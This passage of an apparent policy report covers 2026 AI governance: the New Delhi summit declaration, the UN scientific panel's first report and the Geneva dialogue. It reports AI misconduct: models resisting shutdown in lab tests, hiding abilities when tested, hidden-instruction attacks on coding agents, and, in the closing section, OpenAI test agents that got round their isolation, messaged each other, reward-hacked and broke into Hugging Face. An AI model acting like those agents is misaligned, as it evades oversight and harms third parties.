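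Some campaigners are also official experts, which is a more awkward problem. Ressa and Bengio both signed the Call and, five months later, became co-chairs of the UN Panel. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the superintelligence statement, co-founded IDAIS and helped to oversee both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also helped to oversee both editions. A diplomat could easily mistake these similar appeals and reports for independent opinions, when some of the same people signed or helped to produce all of them.

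A panel that excluded everyone with a public position on AI risk would lose many of the people who know most about it. The UN Panel also has 38 members besides its two co-chairs, disclosure rules and no power to recommend policies. Those safeguards would be tested if the Panel wrote the brief on red lines that the campaign wants, because both co-chairs have already signed a text calling such lines necessary. Other governments would have more reason to trust the brief if members without ties to the campaign led the drafting and the Panel published any dissent.

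## February 2026: the New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. It was the first host from the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The red lines campaigners had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of prohibitions there, but India wanted them to discuss who can use AI and what they gain from it. The declaration had more signatories than any earlier summit text, including the United States, China and Russia. It does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or red lines.

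### What India wanted

Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Language is one barrier to access. Casovan (2026) points out in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that developers have worked mainly in English, which fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak. At the summit, India's government announced eight Indian models meant to cover all 22 of the country's recognised languages.

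India called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars. It opened the summit to the public, unlike the closed event at Bletchley. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, said this was a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants.

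The AI Now Institute wrote a month before the summit that the government also wanted India to lead the Global South and offer a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches to AI. India's model for this is its digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange that it promotes to other developing countries. The institute was sceptical because two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate the payment system that India presents as an alternative to big technology companies.

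India also wanted investment, as France had the year before. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said he expected more than $200 billion over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance will spend its share over seven years and Adani has until 2035.

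### Seven pillars and a list of voluntary projects

The declaration has a short passage on each pillar, and each passage names at least one project. The text and list of signatories come from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Pillar | Project | What it asks of those who join |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation, within national law |
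| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Share successful uses of AI so that other regions can copy them |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Pool tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect research institutions and pool their AI capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform without a name | Exchange knowledge about how to spread AI's benefits through society |
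| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Use them to prepare workers for an economy with more AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | Use them to build systems that need less energy |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The signatories only "take note" of most of the projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to join. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for any project. India does use binding rules at home. Days before the delegates arrived, its technology ministry ordered social media platforms to take down AI-generated content that the authorities had flagged, according to the German broadcaster DW.

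The declaration comes closest to the subject of the first two summits in its passage on security. The governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of trust and say that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They name no dangers, and the terms "risk", "harm", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in the text. Even the Paris statement used the word "safe" and praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

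The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials sent to member governments on 10 February, is almost word for word the text that India released eleven days later. Campaigners who waited for the summit to make their case were therefore too late to change much.

### Who signed, and why the counts differ

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day Vaishnaw claimed "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories, and said he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government then delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

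Published totals vary because countries kept joining afterwards and because some reporters left out the international organisations or counted them as countries.

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| The ministry's later list | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The breakdown for 21 February comes from Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026)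 gives the total as "89 countries and the EU", which leaves out the fund. Casovan's "91 countries" counts both organisations as countries.

The New Delhi declaration was the first summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. China endorsed it despite being "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Iran and Israel both signed, as did Russia and Ukraine. Some large countries of the Global South are missing from the ministry's list of signatories, including South Africa, Pakistan and Nigeria. Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

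### Why the United States signed this time

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, did not explain the decision, and he did not mention the declaration in his speech. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which lists what the delegation came to promote, does not mention it either. The most likely reasons are the declaration's wording and what else Washington wanted from India that week.

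The New Delhi declaration avoids most of what the Trump administration disliked about international AI policy. The Paris statement had prioritized environmental sustainability and narrowing inequalities, and it supported the planned UN panel and dialogue. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios called climate and equity "risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy, and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The New Delhi declaration treats the environment almost entirely as a matter of energy efficiency and promises to respect national sovereignty. It also doesn't mention the UN panel or dialogue. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that this omission is striking because the UN means them to be its main venues for AI governance.

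The United States also used the summit to sell American AI. Kratsios told other governments that "real AI sovereignty" means owning the best available technology and adapting it to local needs, and that they would fall behind if they tried to build everything themselves. He offered American chips and models, along with loans from several US agencies, a new fund at the World Bank, and Peace Corps volunteers to help with installation. India signed a bilateral statement on AI with the United States and joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. Refusing to sign the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward for the United States, and signing it had no drawbacks.

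Brookings reads the signature as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation, though it rejects binding rules and new institutions. Casovan, who attended the summit, heard more talk of cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, and thought it almost resembled the discussions at Bletchley. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

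The United States probably signed the New Delhi declaration because the text was too weak to refuse. The text differed from the one offered in Paris a year earlier, but American policy had not visibly changed. On 12 February the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against the members of the UN Panel, which has no regulatory power, yet both are listed as signatories in New Delhi. Kratsios repeated in his speech that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and warned other countries against efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By that standard, the declaration is hard to describe as anything but symbolic.

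Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, objecting that it lacked clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though that text does not mention national security or explain how governments should organise AI governance.

Still, the signature is some evidence of what the United States will accept. It signed a text under which countries would share benchmarks and testing tools, and it stayed in the network of government institutes that develops such tests. An agreement that places a burden on the United States, such as a duty to tell other governments about a dangerous model, would better show how willing it is to cooperate.

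### What the companies promised

The companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced during the summit. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that three more Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, took part.

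The companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen their testing of models in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

The language commitment has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. Usage data could also be valuable, since companies hold most of it and governments otherwise have to rely on surveys. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomed both ideas but attributed them to the declaration, which contains neither.

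In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits for severe risks and to halt work on any model they could not keep within those limits. The New Delhi commitments add nothing to these promises. Perrigo found no overt mention in them of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

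The executives predicted that AI would soon be much more powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, could arrive within five years. The hall was more than half empty when they spoke, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Both men have a commercial interest in such forecasts. Governments could still have disputed the forecasts, and any that believed them had reason to ask for more than usage statistics.

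### The second International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team released the second edition of its scientific review on 3 February, two weeks before the summit. The first edition, published before Paris, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems and about which the evidence is thinnest. This also reduced the overlap with the UN Panel, whose mandate is much wider.

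The other main change was an attempt to look ahead. The first edition had mostly described the disagreement about how fast AI would progress. For the second, the team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration, which could happen if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues considered the whole range plausible. Each section also lists the main difficulties for policymakers and the gaps in the evidence.

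The findings had become more worrying in several areas:

- AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
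- Models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

The last of these findings affects the others, because a company that relies on pre-release tests may miss a dangerous ability. The review's judgement on loss of control had changed little. AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for it, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision.

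The second edition lists 29 countries with nominees on its advisory panel, including China and India but not the United States, which had nominated an adviser from its Commerce Department in 2025. American companies still reviewed the drafts. No Chinese company appears in the list of industry reviewers, although Zhipu AI had commented on the first edition.

Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword to the review that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and that the world's frameworks for managing AI risks were "still immature". He also praised practical measures such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Bengio presented the review in New Delhi. But the draft declaration EU officials circulated a week after the review's release already had its final wording, and it included none of the measures Vaishnaw had praised. His foreword shows that the host knew the evidence and had chosen to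 leave the subject out of a text for some 90 governments.

### The safety institutes change their name

In early December 2025, the network of government safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024 met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the work. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes, which are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

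The ten members stayed the same, so neither India nor China is a member. The new name describes what the institutes were already doing, and its technical wording may have made it easier for the United States to remain. The name also makes the network's purpose less clear, because a good measurement can help a company sell its model as easily as it can help a government decide that the model is dangerous.

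Before the summit, the members listed their points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the British institute, AISI. They agreed that testers should decide beforehand what they want to learn, publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check whether a model behaves differently in other languages. They had not agreed on how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, or on how to test a whole system, including its tools and internet access, rather than the model alone.

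The network met again in New Delhi and then in Seoul in July 2026, by which time it had finished its first guidance for independent testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and bring out a model's best performance. The last point matters for safety because a test that falls short of this can make a dangerous model look harmless. The institutes plan to work on agents next. The guidance is not binding, but it is one of the few products of the early summits that governments have kept improving.

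### Civil society and the organisers' case

Groups outside government and industry could attend the New Delhi summit, but their access was limited. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute had noted that the organisers of these meetings routinely reserve the second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few others present. It asked whether campaigners should attend at all, since they might achieve more by fighting for national laws or against local data centres.

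The public programme had 793 events. State bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%, according to an analysis quoted in The Federal's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* (2026). A rough word count in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* found "innovation" and "growth" throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) said the involvement of civil society and affected communities was "woefully absent from the start". Road closures and long queues kept some delegates from panels they were due to speak on or attend.

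Safety groups took part on the margins of the summit. AI Safety Connect and The Future Society joined discussions on testing and governance. An OECD panel discussed the form AI developers use to report how they manage risks, under a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Brookings reports that a second version is in preparation.

In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, written for the AI Now Institute after the summit, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) argue that governments and companies borrowed the vocabulary of social movements, such as "democratisation" and "sovereignty", to promote the adoption of AI. They find the resulting commitments vague and the claims about development mostly unproven. In their view, communities in India have lived with automated welfare and identity systems for over a decade, and new projects imposed from above will probably exclude the same people as before. However,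 they do not want to return to Bletchley's agenda. They regard talk of superintelligence and existential risk as centred on the "delusions of billionaires", and they think "impact" at least put people's needs in the conversation.

The case for India's approach starts from the same point. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh argues that the summit made the spread of AI and its results for development legitimate aims of international cooperation, where previously they had come after safety. DFRLab adds that no earlier summit was designed to produce binding standards either, and that governments seeking help with health or farming have good reason to put those uses first. Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI risk for years, was also fairly positive. He said the most important thing was that there were any commitments at all,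 and he wanted governments to develop them into binding ones.

This is a reasonable defence of the agenda but a weaker one of the declaration's text. A government can want AI for its hospitals and also want to know whether the model is safe, and hospitals that depend on foreign models need that assurance more than the countries that build them. The declaration also says little about its own chosen subject. The United States and China, which by Nolan's account control about 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI, did not promise in the declaration to share any of it.

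## July 2026: the UN panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue

The New Delhi declaration did not mention the UN's scientific Panel or Global Dialogue, and the United States had voted against the Panel's members. Both bodies still began work on schedule. The Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report discusses at length AI systems that people may be unable to control. The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue reported agreement on other subjects, mainly access, skills, human rights and the protection of children.

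### How the Panel worked

The members first met in March and had about three months to write the report. They divided into seven working groups, met once in person for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They called the report preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviewed existing research on AI's benefits and risks in areas from farming to elections. It covered only the issues its members considered most pressing. The panel left out military AI, as its mandate requires, and interpreted that limit as also excluding the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

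The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. But when Maria Ressa, one of the two co-chairs, presented it in Geneva, she called it the minimum on which all forty members agree, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening session. She added that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence.

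Governments cannot tell from the report which findings a member disputes. Unlike the UN's climate panel, this Panel does not grade its findings by confidence, so governments also cannot tell how sure its members are of each one. The report describes a randomised trial in Turkish schools and a company's account of its own model in much the same tone.

The members also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio's other project, for several important points. At a Brookings event in late July, participants attributed growing agreement between forums partly to the two reports' shared list of risks, but the overlap between the reports makes that agreement less independent than it looks.

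Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The Panel's report gives a partial answer. Members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, none of which is an AI company. But the report lists members by country, without their employers or declared interests. Ressa mentioned in Geneva that some members come from industry.

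### Capabilities, safeguards and computing power

The firmest findings concern how fast AI is improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The members also cite a study of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The length of the software tasks these agents could complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

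The report's most concrete example is cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with help from such models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The members point out that attackers could use the same ability. Anthropic and its partners therefore limited access to the model, so private companies decided which organisations could strengthen their defences first.

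The Panel judged that safeguards have not kept up. Frontier developers set their own risk thresholds and design most of the tests, while government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The members wrote that without independent testing of the kind required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". AI agents are also vulnerable to attack. In one study, attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

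On the concentration of AI development, the report gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China produced about a third of notable models, up from the 24.2% that Bengio and colleagues cited for 2024, even though it has far less computing power than the United States. Private firms produced 91% of the models.

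A country without its own frontier developers can depend less on foreign companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and no foreign company can withdraw the model. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The members rate a developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and as the maximum available "but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

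### What the Panel found about loss of control

The members call AI agents a "governance step change" because existing institutions oversee software whose output a person checks and are poorly suited to systems that act on their own. According to the report, the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and current oversight cannot manage that risk adequately.

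Some of the support comes from laboratory tests in which AI systems have violated safety instructions to keep people from shutting them down. The members also say that cases of agents breaking instructions are accumulating. No known method guarantees that an agent will obey. Models can also recognise tests and hide what they can do.

The members' other argument is about the use of AI in AI research. On a benchmark called RE-Bench, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, though they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the members reason that systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control. The benchmark results are evidence that agents can do some research tasks, but it is still a prediction that faster research could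 lead to loss of control.

The Panel does not estimate how likely loss of control is or when it might happen. It uses the term more broadly than the International AI Safety Report, which reserves it for severe cases. A single agent ignoring its user and deleting some files could count as loss of control under the Panel's definition but not under the Report's. The Report had found in February that AI systems still lacked the capabilities needed for severe loss of control. The two findings are compatible, but a diplomat who quoted only the Panel's could make severe loss of control sound closer than either group of scientists has shown.

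Both co-chairs went further than the report when speaking for themselves. Bengio told the delegates in Geneva that he thought the present path was "seriously dangerous" and that governments and the public needed to "wake up". Ressa said in the UN's press release that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. According to Brookings, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The report still comes close to giving advice in places. The panel's members wrote that action was needed on AI agents, and they described a UN platform as a promising place for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

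### Where the evidence was thin

The members listed several questions that they could not yet answer with confidence.

| Subject | What the research shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employment of young Americans in exposed occupations fell by about 15% in relative terms; Danish data show almost no effect | The overall effect on work |
| Productivity | Gains on well-defined tasks | Whether these add up to growth across an economy |
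| Biological and chemical misuse by private actors | AI is lowering the expertise needed | How large the risk is, and what could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Rules and standards | More than 40 types exist | Whether they work |
| Effects on people and societies | Documented harms, including deaths linked to chatbots | The cumulative effect on independence and social cohesion |

This list omits loss of control, although experts disagree widely about it. The members offered the list only as a set of examples, so the omission may mean little. Still, a fuller report would be more useful to negotiators if it explained why experts disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

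Before the 2027 report, the members plan to consult more outside experts and publish short briefs. The subjects they named included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing rules, but they did not rule out others. In September they published a brief on AI agents.

### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, along with more than 1,000 organisations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. A UN official gave similar numbers at the opening but described the 4,000 as registrants, which may explain the gap. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, spoke of 193 nations taking part, but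 about thirty sent no delegation. Still, far more countries attended than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI;
- the gap between countries in access and skills;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different countries' rules fit together;
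- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Guterres put safety first among his own priorities. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress with a person who can help. He promised to give the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries.

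The governments emphasized different things. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, Brookings reports. Roberto Viola of the European Commission wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. Kenya's ambassador for technology, Philip Thigo, urged countries of the global South to take a more active role and make sure everyone was included in the discussions, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

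Many delegations cared so much about access because their countries depend on technology from the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes their difficult choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. In the consultations before the meeting, governments had ranked capacity-building above safety. China offered to help other countries build up their own AI, and less than two weeks after Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants at the Brookings event noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined.

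Strickland's speech was a small change for the United States, which had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch and said both UN bodies exceeded the UN's mandate. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, answered that charge at the opening by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That passage supports holding a discussion, which is all that took place in Geneva, but it would not settle whether a UN body should regulate companies.

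### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs' summary identifies four "areas of emerging convergence", as UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Countries remain divided by differences in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps will take sustained investment and cooperation.
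3. Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The first two points are mainly about development and access, the third is about rights, and the fourth is about cooperation. None is about frontier safety. The word "risks" appears once, in the first point, and there is no mention of frontier models, testing or loss of control. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI had taken up a quarter of the programme, but the closest the four points come to that theme is a phrase about "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

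The co-chairs listed points on which they saw agreement, so the omission does not mean that nobody raised the subject. On the second day, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired a session, repeated Guterres's call for common baselines. But some governments wanted computing power and others wanted common safety tests, and computing power was easier to agree on because a promise to help poorer countries build skills places no limits on anyone's AI industry.

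"Safety" also meant different things to different participants. Most groups outside government had ranked it first in the consultations, but the ranking is poor evidence of support for rules on frontier models, because some of these groups wanted less attention paid to such models. The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026), for example, asked the Dialogue to move "beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" in its approach to AI safety.

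Child protection did better: Guterres raised it in his speech, and the summary listed it among the areas of convergence. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had already adopted a declaration on children's safety online in June. Tammsaar said states could put their political differences aside on this cause. But governments did not negotiate the summary, so even its points of agreement do not count as a universal text, which is step 4 on the five-step scale.

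### What civil society groups found missing

Five coalitions of civil society groups published their own account on 31 July, while the co-chairs were still preparing theirs. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they welcomed the meeting as an important start but found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it. They also said that some sessions covered human rights much more thoroughly than others, and that people outside government had few chances to speak directly with officials. They wanted the next Dialogue to address AI's environmental footprint explicitly.

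They asked the co-chairs to include two things that are missing from the four areas of convergence. One was a precautionary approach to developing and using AI, which would mean acting against serious risks before the evidence is complete. The other was a call for bans or moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples included:

- mass surveillance using biometric data, such as people's faces;
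- social scoring that leads to worse treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- AI that enables lethal force or selects targets without meaningful human control;
- systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Only the last of these deals mainly with a danger specific to highly capable models. Weapons are largely outside the Dialogue's mandate. The coalitions cited the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI to show that governments had already accepted the principle. That resolution does not name any systems, so the coalitions were asking for a more specific commitment than governments had made.

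The coalitions' procedural requests included help with visas, especially for people from the global South, and more online and regional consultations. They asked organisers to confirm speakers in advance, make any changes to panels at least two weeks before the event, and provide another way to contribute for people who could not attend or did not get a chance to speak. They also asked the next co-chairs to consult at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to all kinds of participants, and to build closer links with the AI summits.

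Some critics want more than better speaking arrangements. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. They object that the Dialogue treated wider access to AI as good in itself and seldom named the companies and governments responsible for harm. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of these harms, so governments should move on to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines while continuing to discuss less settled questions.

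### Should a first meeting seek commitments?

The co-chairs had a reasonable case for waiting. Tammsaar told the opening session that the aim was to understand differences rather than eliminate them. He told the press the same day that, until recently, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI governance (transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Officials from those countries need to know what the technology can do and what other states want before they negotiate limits on it. Many would have had good reason to distrust draft obligations that others had written before they arrived. The General Assembly had also allowed only two days for the dialogue and left any negotiated "common understandings" to 2027.

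Asked what the meeting would produce, López cited the summary and the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others list existing projects to encourage cooperation. Tammsaar hoped that, in the long run, the Dialogue would start a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the two-month conference in 1945 that founded the United Nations with a binding charter.

"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," Guterres said when the Panel's report came out, as quoted in UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The next Dialogue takes place ten months after the first. At the rate the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete would double at least once in that time and perhaps twice. The Assembly has authorised only one more meeting so far.

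Before the meeting, NYU CIC had proposed a more ambitious aim for the Dialogue, a Global AI Governance Roadmap whose first annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models. Such a framework could build trust, because a government that cannot test a model could rely on another country's results if both used the same methods. But states would have had to negotiate the framework, and they had not given the Geneva meeting a mandate to do so.

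Baerbock suggested a way to avoid the choice, telling reporters that countries did not have to wait for all 193 members to agree. She gave the example of India's response to Grok, a chatbot that could produce undressed images of women and girls from photographs. By her account, India said the app could not operate there with that feature, which was soon disabled. This approach works for harms that a national regulator can see in a finished product, but it would be less useful against dangers that arise inside a developer's laboratory in another country.

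Participants at the Brookings event viewed the Geneva meeting broadly favourably. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The meeting did well by the co-chairs' own standard because it brought in countries that had been absent from earlier talks, but it did less to prepare them for a negotiation on frontier AI. López said the summary and the Panel's work would provide the basis for the 2027 talks, so states that want to discuss loss of control will have to rely mainly on the Panel's report.

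The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, appointed in October, are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit.

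## July to September 2026: AI agents cause breaches, and slowing development is debated at the General Assembly

The Geneva Dialogue closed on 7 July 2026. Within a week, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By late September, when leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for AI development to slow down, and António Guterres wanted governments to coordinate the slowdown.

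### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, without many of the safeguards in its public products, to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service, where they also left messages for one another.

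Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. The agents rarely gave up, and they searched other companies' computers for answers. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. No person directed the individual steps.

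Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means that a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The cheating at Hugging Face gained the agents nothing. Most already had an answer the grader would have accepted, but they carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the grader also checked how they got there.

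Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part in it. One stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then resumed after another agent told it to go ahead.

OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these were. The company also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

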